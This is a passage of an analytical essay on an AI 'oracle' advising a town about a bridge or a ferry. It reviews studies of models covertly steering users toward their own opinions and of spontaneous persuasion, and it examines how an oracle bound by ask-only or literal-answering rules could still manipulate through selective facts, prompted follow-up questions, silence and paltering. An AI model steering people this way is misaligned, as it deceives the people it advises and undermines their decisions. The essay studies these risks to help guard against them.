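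In the hypothetical condition, the replies one-sidedly criticized the user's position 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model and 16% of the time when the user agreed. The gap was wider for one-sided praise of the side the user opposed, at 36% and 4%. Overall, 85% of the critical replies never mentioned that the model had its own view.

A user who knew these rates could partly work out the hidden opinion. Half of the users in the experiment leaned against the model, so after a one-sidedly critical reply the chance that the model disagreed was

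0.46 / (0.46 + 0.16) ≈ 74%.

That still leaves one critical reply in four coming from a model that agreed with the user, and ordinary users don't know the rates.

The tilt can be hard to notice in a single reply. When forced to choose, Claude Sonnet 5 picked the view that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. It offered to test the opinions of users who agreed and users who disagreed. It told a user who thought the question unacceptable that this was "probably too absolute", and suggested that people may ask if they are tactful. It told a user who thought the question acceptable that it generally is, as long as people don't feel entitled to an answer. Both replies sound like careful questioning but lead to the model's own position.

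Models differed widely in how much their positions influenced their replies. The table gives the results for the public policy questions in the hypothetical condition.

| Model | Strength of its forced choice (0 to 4) | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.37 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 2.84 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.69 | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
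| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.76 | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly reinforced whatever the user already thought. An advisor like this keeps its own opinion out, but it would make both the town's bridge supporters and its ferry supporters more confident without testing either group's views. Grok often argued for its own side and almost always gave a verdict, though it hardly ever presented it as its own opinion.

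Sonnet and Muse each declined to give a verdict in about 88% of their policy replies. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse was concealing strong opinions while Sonnet was withholding weak ones. Muse never stated a view in 282 policy replies, and its own influence on those replies was too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence that an advisor can hold a firm opinion and still give balanced help, at least on the subjects where its developers have presumably worked hardest to make it neutral. It doesn't show that Muse is balanced on every subject. Across all subjects, 19% of its hypothetical replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position, and it disclosed a view in none of them.

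The models were most restrained on politics. They pushed their own views more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas, for which Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable public test of bias. A developer could therefore make an oracle strictly neutral about elections without stopping it from steering a town on whether neighbours should meet every day.

The experiment also found traces of hidden opinions inside the models. On policy questions, Ministral followed the user's lean almost perfectly. But a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could still identify which side the model had picked with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. The researchers then pushed the internal activity in the direction opposite to the model's own view. This reversed the lean of replies in two of the three models they could test this way, though it had little effect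 when users asked for an argument for one side. An auditor might one day use these methods to detect or remove a tilt that doesn't show in the answers. But the probe may partly be detecting something else, such as the model's general persona as an assistant.

The results have other limits. A model's "opinion" here means only the side it picks when it has to choose. Language models did all the scoring, and each type of request had a single English template. Every user who wanted help also stated a leaning, though the town as a whole might not have one.

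An advisor can also have views about what should matter. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users who stated an unusual value, such as a concern for palindromes, and described a decision in which it conflicted with an ordinary benefit such as money. It scored whether each model accepted the value or steered the user towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models gave the most support to human agency across six kinds of behaviour combined, but the least on this one. A resident who would pay more to keep meeting neighbours on the ferry deck could face similar resistance, even from an advisor with no view about bridges.

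### Whether a tilted answer changes the decision

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) found that training can accidentally make a model try to persuade users more often. After training on truthful arguments about harmless subjects, a small model tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories in 59% of tests, up from 23%, although nobody had told it to persuade. The study counted how often the model argued for a position and did not measure whether users' beliefs changed, so it doesn't show that anyone was persuaded.

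Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, also examined replies rather than their effects. They simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users who had questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. Another model checked the replies for forty persuasive techniques. Even without instructions to persuade, the models used at least one technique in all but three of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on Reddit about the same questions.

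That near-total figure is less alarming than it looks, because the most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies, and an advisor that never gave reasons would be useless. Framing, which appeared in 34%, is closer to what should worry the town. When the models were instructed to persuade, framing was much more common, and prompts for the user to reflect appeared in under 4% of replies, compared with about 21% without those instructions. A lack of such prompts might therefore be a better warning sign than the presence of arguments.

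*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured an actual decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Roughly a quarter of the 572 people in the study served as the human advisors.

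| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From the AI | £25.8 |
| From another person | £28.3 |
| None | £30.4 |

The differences in average donations were not statistically significant, even though participants rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors. This suggests that people can admire an advisor without following its advice, but the AI's advice may still have had an effect. The reported statistics are consistent with the AI lowering the average donation by as much as £10 or raising it by about £1, compared with no advice. The advice could also have raised some people's donations and lowered others', leaving the average unchanged.

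The AI doesn't seem to have pressed its own view. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it named a figure in the conversations, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors. It endorsed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. The experiment therefore tested an agreeable advisor and provides little evidence about one that keeps pushing in one direction. A model's answer to a forced choice may also be a poor guide to what it will recommend in conversation.

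Other research has found larger effects. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. Models instructed to persuade have moved political opinions by about ten points. It is still unclear whether an undisclosed bias changes many decisions.

In the donation experiment, people tended to find their advisor less manipulative when they thought it agreed with them. An advisor could exploit this by agreeing with the residents on everything except the point that decides the vote.

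### Whether the advisor should say what it thinks

Pradhan and colleagues recommend that models disclose when their own position is shaping their advice. Disclosure is feasible, since Sonnet did it in 42% of its critical replies. But it doesn't make the help more balanced, because replies that disclosed a view pushed at least as hard as replies that concealed one. Knowing about a bias doesn't fully protect the listener either. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that warning people about a flattering AI changed what they thought of it without reliably reducing its influence.

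With a superior advisor, the trouble is that residents may have good reason to defer to it. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that the bridge is the better choice. An engineer whom she expects to be right 60% of the time then recommends it. She should raise her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%,

and she will still prefer the ferry. If the recommendation comes from an oracle that she expects to be right 95% of the time, she should raise it to

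(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 89%.

One honest sentence from the oracle has settled the matter for her, and she may see no point in reading the rest of the answer. Like the patients Jamal mentioned, the residents don't have to follow a recommendation, but that freedom means less when rejecting the advice looks foolish.

The calculation assumes that one option is better and that the oracle probably knows which. That is reasonable if the residents want the same things and disagree only about the facts. But if they disagree about whether a quick crossing is worth more than a daily meeting on deck, it is unclear what the oracle would be right about 95% of the time. Its knowledge of steel and rents gives it no special authority on that question, though many residents may assume it does.

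If the oracle states an opinion, it should separate its forecast from its priorities. It might say that it expects rents to rise, and that it favours the bridge because it values the night ambulance more than the meetings on deck. A resident with the opposite priorities could accept the forecast and still vote for the ferry. If the oracle gave only a recommendation, she could only trust the oracle or ignore it.

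On matters of value, an advisor that can give the same help whichever option it prefers shows the residents more respect by withholding its opinion, because they then have to work out their own priorities. If it can't keep its help balanced, it should say what it thinks, since the residents can resist an opinion they know about more easily than one they have mistaken for fact. They could also vote provisionally before hearing the advisor's opinion and again afterward, to see how many people changed their minds.

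## Answering only when asked

An advisor that can't keep its opinion out of its answers could at least wait until somebody wants an answer. Suppose the oracle follows two rules:

1. It sends nothing unless the town has put a question to it.
2. Its reply covers that question and nothing else.

Under the ask-only rule, the oracle still chooses which of several true replies to send, so it could steer through selection, wording and order. But the rule lets the town set the agenda. An oracle that wants the bridge can't raise the subject in a year when nobody is thinking about it, or remind every household about ambulances the night before the vote. The rule is also easy to enforce because anyone with a record of the conversation can see whether a question came before each message, whereas it takes an expert to tell whether a summary of the costs is slanted.

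The rule also spares residents advice they don't want. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from ChatGPT or a colleague. Unrequested help threatened participants' sense of competence more than help they had asked for, and this made them less willing to accept it. In a second experiment with 571 people, offering help was about as threatening as supplying it automatically, so even "Would you like to hear about rents?" might annoy the town. However, both experiments used imaginary scenarios and measured how welcome the help was rather than how useful it was, and a warning about soft ground is worth having even if it offends the engineer.

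### Science arbiters and honest brokers

Human experts face a similar choice about how much to volunteer. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke describes several roles for experts. A "science arbiter" answers decision-makers' questions when science can settle them. An "honest broker" clarifies the available options and sometimes adds to them. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows people their options without telling them which to choose.

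The ask-only oracle is close to a science arbiter. If the town asks it to compare the bridge with the ferry, it compares only those two. An honest broker might add that a small second ferry could run at night, which would get ambulances across without bringing in commuters. Many residents might prefer that to either option they had been arguing about, but the ask-only oracle wouldn't mention it.

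But adding an option can steer the vote too. Suppose the bridge would beat the ferry by 52 votes to 48, and five of the bridge's supporters care mainly about ambulances. If the night ferry joins the ballot and those five switch to it, the existing ferry wins with 48 votes to the bridge's 47. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book, notes that the honest broker has no stake in the outcome. An oracle that did have a stake could sway the result by choosing which options to add.

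Pielke (2007) warns in his book's closing chapter that scientists often present themselves as arbiters while using their authority to promote a cause. The ask-only rule stops the oracle from campaigning openly, but its answers can still favor a cause.

### Questions that come from answers

People seldom ask an advisor just one question. If the oracle tells residents that the bridge would cost more until its twenty-second year, they will probably ask about loans next. If it tells them that commuters would move in, they will probably ask about housing. After several rounds, they could know a great deal about one subject and almost nothing about the other, even though the oracle only answered what they asked.

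As an illustration, suppose the town asks five questions, and each of the four follow-ups has an 80% chance of arising from the previous answer. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four follow-ups are independent of the oracle is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

Even if each of the four follow-up questions had only a 20% chance of arising from the previous answer, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

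A question that arises from an answer may still be the right one to ask, so these figures measure influence, not steering. The oracle steers when it could have given an equally good answer that would have prompted a different question. If it can word each of its first four answers to prompt either of two follow-ups, it can choose among 16 conversations that all start with the same question.

The US Supreme Court is a human institution that has to wait for questions. It can hear only the cases that people bring, but its opinions can indicate which cases the justices would like to see. Baird and Jacobi (2009), in *Judicial Agenda Setting Through Signaling and Strategic Litigant Responses*, scored how much priority the justices seemed to give each of eleven policy areas between 1953 and 1995, using signs such as overturned precedents, separate opinions and front-page coverage. When the score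 for discrimination was above average, the Court decided about 62 discrimination cases in the fourth and fifth years afterward combined, compared with about 44 when it was below average. Ten of the eleven areas showed an increase.

Public concern about discrimination could have prompted both the signals and the lawsuits. But the delay matches the time a case takes to reach the Court, and a similar increase appeared in the appeals courts a year earlier. This suggests lawyers were bringing more cases, not only that the justices were selecting more of them.

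Chatbots often suggest the user's next question. According to *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), users often rely on these suggestions in long conversations. The ask-only rule would ban them, but the oracle could steer users in much the same way by mentioning "effects on housing" in passing and waiting for someone to ask.

### The fault under the bridge

Suppose an earthquake fault runs under the river, and nobody in the town knows about it. The residents ask about construction costs, crossing times and jobs. The oracle answers all three questions truthfully, and the town builds its bridge across the fault. (A question about cost might cover earthquake damage, depending on how broadly the oracle reads it.)

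The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) describes a similar case in a Scottish maternity clinic. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but her doctor never mentioned this risk. The doctor testified that she would have explained it if Montgomery had asked about it specifically. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he developed cerebral palsy from lack of oxygen. A planned caesarean would have prevented his injuries.

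The lower courts found for the health board, relying on a 1985 decision that generally let doctors follow accepted medical practice in deciding which risks to volunteer. One of the judges in that case had added that a doctor must answer a specific question truthfully and as fully as the patient requires. The lower courts held that this duty didn't apply because Montgomery had expressed only general worries. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour and called the weight given to a patient's failure to ask "profoundly unsatisfactory", because the patients who most need information know too little to ask for it. Many also feel too intimidated to ask. Even a well-informed person can miss the question that matters, as Montgomery did, though she had studied molecular biology and her mother and sister were both family doctors.

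The doctor said nothing because she thought that a serious injury was very unlikely, that most women who heard of the risk would request a caesarean, and that this wouldn't be in their interests. An oracle whose goal was to get the bridge built could likewise stay silent about a risk because it predicted what the town would choose, and still follow the ask-only rule. It could also predict which questions each answer would prompt, and avoid answers that might lead anyone to ask about the ground.

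Residents may also take the oracle's silence as reassurance. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the site has some serious hidden problem, and believes that the oracle would volunteer such a problem 90% of the time. When it volunteers nothing, she should lower her estimate to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

But an ask-only oracle never volunteers anything, so its silence is not evidence and the figure should have stayed at 10%. If she has misunderstood the rule, she will think the site is about nine times safer than she has reason to. Being suspicious helps residents little. They can sometimes force a biased advisor to disclose bad news by assuming the worst when it is silent, but an ask-only oracle can always explain its silence by saying that nobody asked.

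The obvious remedy is to let the oracle volunteer some things. *PROPER Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that looks for needs its users haven't expressed. Its advantage over other systems was largest in tasks where unstated risks, constraints or trade-offs mattered most. However, the town would have to decide what the oracle may volunteer. In the 1985 case, another judge proposed that doctors should disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. An earthquake fault clearly meets that standard, but so do higher rents, and an oracle that volunteered everything significant would be setting the agenda again. If it could volunteer only serious dangers to life, it would mention the fault and leave the town to ask about rents. The residents would lose little control, since hardly any of them would choose not to know about such dangers.

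### Asking the oracle what to ask

The town could avoid needing an exception to the ask-only rule by asking the oracle, "What should we be asking?" The oracle might reply with "Is the ground stable?" and "What would happen to rents?" *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that the most valuable contribution is sometimes a question that changes what people consider relevant, and that an assistant should offer such questions as invitations to explore. Asking the oracle for questions may well save the town from the fault, but residents will almost certainly ask whatever it suggests, so it will set the agenda for the rest of the conversation. They could keep more control of the agenda by first collecting questions from the ferry's captain, the engineer and one another, and then asking the oracle what they had missed.

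"Is there anything else?" gives the oracle just as much freedom, though it sounds more modest. The literal answer is yes, because the oracle knows thousands of other things about the bridge, and it has to decide which are worth mentioning. If it mentions the fault, the question was very useful. If it replies "nothing important", it strongly reassures the town, but that reassurance depends entirely on what the oracle considers important. A town that ended every conversation with this question would in effect have dropped the second half of the ask-only rule.

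The town would do better to name the standard itself by asking, "Is there anything that would make most of us regret building the bridge?" and then asking the same about keeping the ferry. The oracle still has to predict what people would regret, but it no longer chooses what counts as important. The town also has to make clear that open questions like these count as requests for information. The lower courts in Montgomery's case refused to treat a patient's general anxiety as such a request.

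### Silence and later advice

An advisor's silence on one question can affect how people treat its advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. For each one, participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input seemed beneficial, but the researchers picked two of the middle four decisions at random, and on those the AI displayed only "No advice available."

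Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often participants switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves most expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The drop among the less confident participants wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was. How expert people thought they were predicted how they reacted to the silences, but their actual accuracy didn't.

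Among the self-rated experts, the AI's silences seem to have prevented a decline in following its advice. When their first choice was wrong, those who always received advice followed it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI was sometimes silent went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires confident people because they have to keep weighing it against their own judgment. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

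The experiment is only an analogue for the ask-only rule, because the system, rather than the users, chose when to stay silent. An oracle that can choose this could time its silences to make the captain and the engineer more receptive to its next answer. An ask-only oracle that has to answer every question can't, which is an advantage of the rule. But if confident people tire of constant advice, the captain and the engineer might still listen more closely to an oracle that speaks only when asked.

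### Having an oracle to ask

Being able to consult an advisor can change how people decide, even if the advisor answers only when asked. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people obscure questions about films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was a mistake.

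In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, compared with 2% for those who could request its advice. In a similar experiment where the advice appeared automatically, the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. Making people ask for advice therefore did almost nothing to preserve their willingness to say "I don't know". When participants could request advice, their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 11%. Paying them for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones made them more cautious, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

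Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the effect to merely having access to AI. However, participants who could request advice did so for more than five of the six questions on average, so the experiments can't show whether the effect comes from having an advisor or from using one. A superior advisor would also usually be right about the uniform, and then answering would be sensible. The town faces a greater risk in matters of value. Its equivalent of "I don't know" is postponing the vote, and a fluent answer might persuade residents to vote before they have worked out how much they care about meeting on the ferry deck.

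Good advice can also make people investigate less themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who receives AI advice and then decides how much more to find out at her own expense, and shows that the advice can lead to a worse final decision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a correct decision is worth 100 to the town, and a survey that would settle the matter costs 30.

| | Chance of being right without the survey | Expected gain from the survey | Does the town pay for it? | Chance of a correct decision | Net value |
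|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 50% | 50 | Yes | 100% | 70 |
| With the oracle's answer | 80% | 20 | No | 80% | 80 |

The town is better off overall because it saves the cost of the survey, but it makes the wrong decision one time in five. This would matter less with an oracle that was almost always right, but the residents would also stop checking, and so would be less likely to notice if the oracle began to steer them.

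Asking can also become a habit. In three studies with 2,691 people, Collins, Jurafsky and Hawkins (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026) found that using AI for a simple task made people more likely to use it again in the same session, and that on average people used it more than they thought. The people of a town could believe they consult their oracle only on difficult matters when they ask it about nearly everything.

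### The Whispering Earring

"The Whispering Earring", a story in Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), takes this habit to its limit. A magical earring whispers advice that is always better than what its wearer would have thought of. At first it advises only on major decisions, then on breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements. The wearers become rich and much loved, and none is known to have regretted following its advice. After they die, the priests preparing their bodies find that the parts of the brain responsible for higher thought have wasted away.

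The earring speaks unasked, so it breaks the ask-only rule. If it answered only questions, it could no longer volunteer advice about breakfast, but its wearer would soon learn that asking always led to a better result than deciding alone. She would ask each question freely and sensibly, and could still end up asking about everything. The rule would slow this down, and she could stop at any point, but she would never have a good reason to stop on any particular occasion.

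People already hand some decisions to chatbots they choose to consult. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the replies word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for users to hand over value-laden decisions in this way. But in a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average, so user satisfaction is a poor safeguard.

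Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself. They also see no harm in losing a skill, unless people need it to understand the world or act on their own values. The earring's wearers lose this kind of skill. Their lack of regret doesn't show otherwise, because they may no longer be able to judge what they have lost.

Some readers are less troubled by the story. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”* suggests that the wearer may live on in the earring, if being the same person depends on how a mind works rather than what it is made of. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, replies that the earring makes better decisions than the wearer would have made, in service of the same goals. The town is in a similar position if it asks "Which should we build?" every time and always votes for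 the answer. It may get what it wants, but the vote only confirms the oracle's choice.

One early reader of the story said he would wear the earring for only a day or two each week, and take it off for a month if it ever told him to do something he could see no plausible reason for. A town could likewise decide some matters without its oracle and refuse advice whose reasons it couldn't understand. The first thing the earring whispers to every new wearer is "Better for you if you take me off", and it never repeats the suggestion to anyone who ignores it. Under the ask-only rule, it would give that warning only to wearers who asked whether they should be wearing it.

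## Answering the literal question

Even an oracle that speaks only when asked must decide how much to say. The strictest policy is literal answering, in which the oracle answers the question exactly as worded and adds nothing. If residents ask whether the bridge would cost more in total than the ferry over thirty years, the oracle says only "No", because the bridge becomes cheaper overall after its twenty-second year. It doesn't mention rents, ambulances or the ferry's engine.

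An oracle has thousands of ways to report three facts out of ten, but only one literal answer to that question, so two oracles with opposite wishes would have to give the same answer. The rule is easier to check than most because a resident needs only the question, the answer and the facts, and doesn't have to judge what the oracle should have thought important. Residents who know the rule can take "No" as a statement about thirty-year costs and not as a hint that the bridge is a good idea.

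These advantages depend on the question. A literal answer to "What would the bridge do to the town?" could describe any of the bridge's effects, so the oracle would be as free to select facts as before.

### The design that never collapsed

Suppose a resident asks, "Has any bridge of this design collapsed?" and the oracle answers "No", which is true only because nobody has ever built one.

The answer could badly mislead her. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the design is unsound. She assumes that ten such bridges exist, and that each would have had a 20% chance of collapsing by now if the design were unsound. After hearing "No", she would lower her estimate to

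(0.3 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.3 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

Since there are no such bridges, the answer is no evidence about the design, and her estimate should have stayed at 30%.

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains why people understand more than a speaker literally says. Conversation is usually cooperative, so listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation's purpose requires and no more, to say only what he believes and has evidence for, and to be relevant and clear. If the words alone seem to fall short, listeners work out what else the speaker must think. Grice called the result an implicature, roughly what a listener reasonably takes a speaker to mean beyond the literal words. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be pointless if the passer-by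 knew the garage was shut, so the driver takes him to mean that it is probably open.

The resident reasons the same way. If nobody had ever built such a bridge, a cooperative speaker would have told her, so she concludes that some are standing. Grice notes that a speaker who quietly breaks one of these expectations is liable to mislead, unlike one who openly refuses to say more. An advisor that palters misleads on purpose. The literal oracle misleads her even if it has no goals, because its rule forbids the sentence that would correct her mistake.

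Computer scientists met this problem in the 1970s, when they built programs that answered questions about databases in ordinary English. Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, imagined a user asking which students got an F in a certain course in spring 1977. The program returns an empty list. When the user asks further questions, it replies that nobody failed the course, and then that nobody passed it. It reports that the course didn't take place only when the user asks whether it did, a behavior Kaplan called "stonewalling".

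He also showed how a respondent can detect the misunderstanding from the question alone. If the resident had known that nobody had built the design, she would have known the answer was "No" and had no reason to ask. Her question therefore shows she thinks such bridges exist, and a bare "No" seems to confirm it. When Kaplan's program found nothing, it checked the parts of the question separately and reported the one that had failed, as in "I don't know of any linguistics courses." The town's oracle could reply, "Nobody has built a bridge of this design." That still answers the literal question, since a bridge that doesn't exist can't have collapsed.

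In *Preventing False Inferences*, Joshi, Webber and Weischedel adopted a more general rule. If a true answer may lead the listener to infer something false, the speaker should add enough to prevent it. A student who asks near the end of term whether he can drop a course should hear that he can't, but that he can ask for more time to finish the work. Likewise, if the town asks whether the ferry can take ambulances at night and the literal answer is "No", the advisor should add that it could if the town paid a night crew.

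Joshi and colleagues recognized that no system can anticipate every false conclusion, so they limited the duty to facts that the system has to consult anyway to answer the question. The limited duty covers the untested design, because the oracle has to look for such bridges before it can say that none has collapsed. It would not require the oracle to mention an earthquake fault. But the limit is hard to apply to a superintelligence, which may draw on nearly everything it knows for any answer. It could foresee far more false conclusions than it had room to correct, and choosing which to correct would mean selecting facts again.

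### Bronston's Swiss bank account

American courts have had to decide who is to blame when a true answer under oath misleads the questioner. In 1966 the film producer Samuel Bronston testified at a bankruptcy hearing about his company. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques of more than $180,000.

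A jury convicted Bronston of perjury and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably have inferred that there was no personal account. But the perjury statute applied to witnesses who state something they don't believe, and Bronston had only implied something he didn't believe. One more question would have exposed the evasion, and the Court held that it was the lawyer's job to notice that the reply didn't answer the question and to ask again.

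Burger had practical reasons for putting the burden on the questioner. Nervous or confused witnesses often give unresponsive answers in good faith. Juries would have to guess which witnesses had meant to mislead, and the fear of prosecution might discourage people from testifying at all.

A literal oracle in Bronston's place would have had to say "Yes", because its rule requires it to answer the question it was asked. But its answers are more dangerous than his in one respect. The Court relied on the mismatch between question and reply to alert the lawyer, and there is no mismatch when the oracle answers "No" to the question about collapsed bridges. Burger drew a similar contrast using the trial judge's example of someone who entered a shop fifty times in a day but says "five times" when asked how many. He wrote that this reply "contains nothing to alert the questioner that he may be side-tracked",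 and he doubted that it was even technically true.

The burden seems much less fair to the town than to the lawyer. Lawyers are trained to question witnesses this way and can usually call others. Burger quotes Montesquieu's view that false testimony was less dangerous in England than in France because the English let the accused call their own witnesses. Even with these advantages, Bronston's questioner missed the follow-up. The residents have no opposing lawyer, and they are questioning something that can predict which follow-ups will occur to them.

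The reasons for protecting witnesses hardly apply to an oracle either, since it won't refuse to testify for fear of prison and should seldom misunderstand a question. In a footnote, Burger explains why the law of fraud is stricter than the law of perjury. A fraudster selects and arranges the true statements the victim hears, whereas in court the questioner largely controls what the witness discloses. Literal answering is supposed to give the town that control, but the residents, like Nadine Montgomery, have it only on subjects they know to ask about.

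### Questions without a single literal meaning

It can also be hard to tell whether an answer is literally true. In the US Supreme Court case *Thompson v. United States* (2025), Thompson had taken three loans from one bank, for $110,000, $20,000 and $89,000. When he received a bill for about $269,000 including interest, he disputed it and said he had borrowed $110,000. The Court held that a law against false statements to a federal agency doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. It left a lower court to decide whether his statement was false, and agreed that this depended partly on context. Thompson conceded that the same words would have been false in reply to "did you borrow $269,000?"

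Justice Samuel Alito added the example of a girl who has eaten all twelve cookies on a plate. When her mother asks whether she ate them all, she says, "I ate three." This is true in isolation, but Alito considers it false as an answer to her mother's question. He sees no clear line between statements that are false in context and those that are merely misleading. Residents checking the oracle's answers could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an answer was true.

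Many questions also leave out something the answer depends on. "Is it safe?" has no literal answer until someone specifies an acceptable risk, a period and a group of people. If the piers have a 10% chance of failing within a century, and the risk is the same every year, they have about a 0.1% chance of failing in the first year.

| Period | Chance of failure | Safe if the limit is 0.5%? | Safe if the limit is 2%? |
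|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Ten years | 1.0% | No | Yes |
| Thirty years | 3.1% | No | No |
| A century | 10% | No | No |

The answer may change again depending on whether the question concerns people crossing the bridge, boats passing under it or the workers who build it. Even an honest oracle would have to choose a reading. An oracle that wanted the bridge could say "Yes" by considering only one year, and one that wanted the ferry could say "No" by considering a century.

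The advisor could state its assumption, as in "Yes, if you accept a 2% chance of failure over ten years." This is much better than a bare "Yes", but it goes beyond answering the literal question, and residents may take 2% as the level of risk that sensible people accept.

The oracle could instead ask what the town means by "safe". Asking "Safe for whom, over what period, and with what chance of failure?" lets the residents define the term. But it also directs their attention, since people who had been thinking about the cost will start thinking about collapse. Asking "Do you mean safe for children walking to school?" would direct their attention far more strongly. The oracle could also steer by choosing when to ask. If it asked what "safe" meant for the bridge but answered "Yes" for the ferry, only the bridge would sound risky.

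The town could limit this by requiring the oracle to ask for any missing term that would change the answer, without suggesting a value, and to apply the same terms to both options. Better still, residents could ask for the chance of failure over each period and decide for themselves what counts as safe.

### Learning not to read between the lines

Defenders of literal answering can reply that "No" misleads only people who expect ordinary conversation. Once residents know that the oracle never volunteers anything, they will stop reading implicatures into its answers and ask whether anyone has built such a bridge. Grice's theory partly supports this reply, because implicatures depend on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, and speakers can cancel them by making clear that they aren't cooperating.

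But this would demand a lot of the residents. Every voter would have to know the rule, believe it and remember it, including those who hear the oracle's answer from a neighbour. They would also have to suppress the habit of reading implicatures into answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, people process implicatures all the time and are mostly unaware of it. Grice thought that departing radically from normal conversational practice would take a good deal of effort, and Kaplan expected people to assume that a machine using ordinary language follows the ordinary conventions. Residents who overcame the habit would then have to think of the missing questions, such as whether anyone has built one of these bridges, how many there are, how old they are, and whether their owners closed any before they could fall.

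Experiments suggest that people can partly adjust to an unhelpful speaker. The most relevant experiment is in Dulcinati and Pouscoulous's *Quantity implicatures in a competitive game*.

The study's 140 participants chose between two cards after reading a simulated player's description of the winning one. The key descriptions were literally true of both cards but suggested only one. For example, "Most of the objects are lamps" is literally true of a card with only lamps, but it suggests a card that also has other objects. Participants who ignored these implicatures would have picked each card about half the time.

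Participants followed the implicature most often when they believed the other player was helping them. When they believed they faced an opponent who was free to lie, their choices were indistinguishable from chance. But when the opponent wasn't allowed to lie, they followed the implicature more often than chance, though less often than with a helper. Dulcinati and Pouscoulous suggest that people tend to see a false implicature as a kind of lie, and so expect a ban on lying to rule it out. The town could make the same mistake about a literal oracle because it knows that every answer is true.

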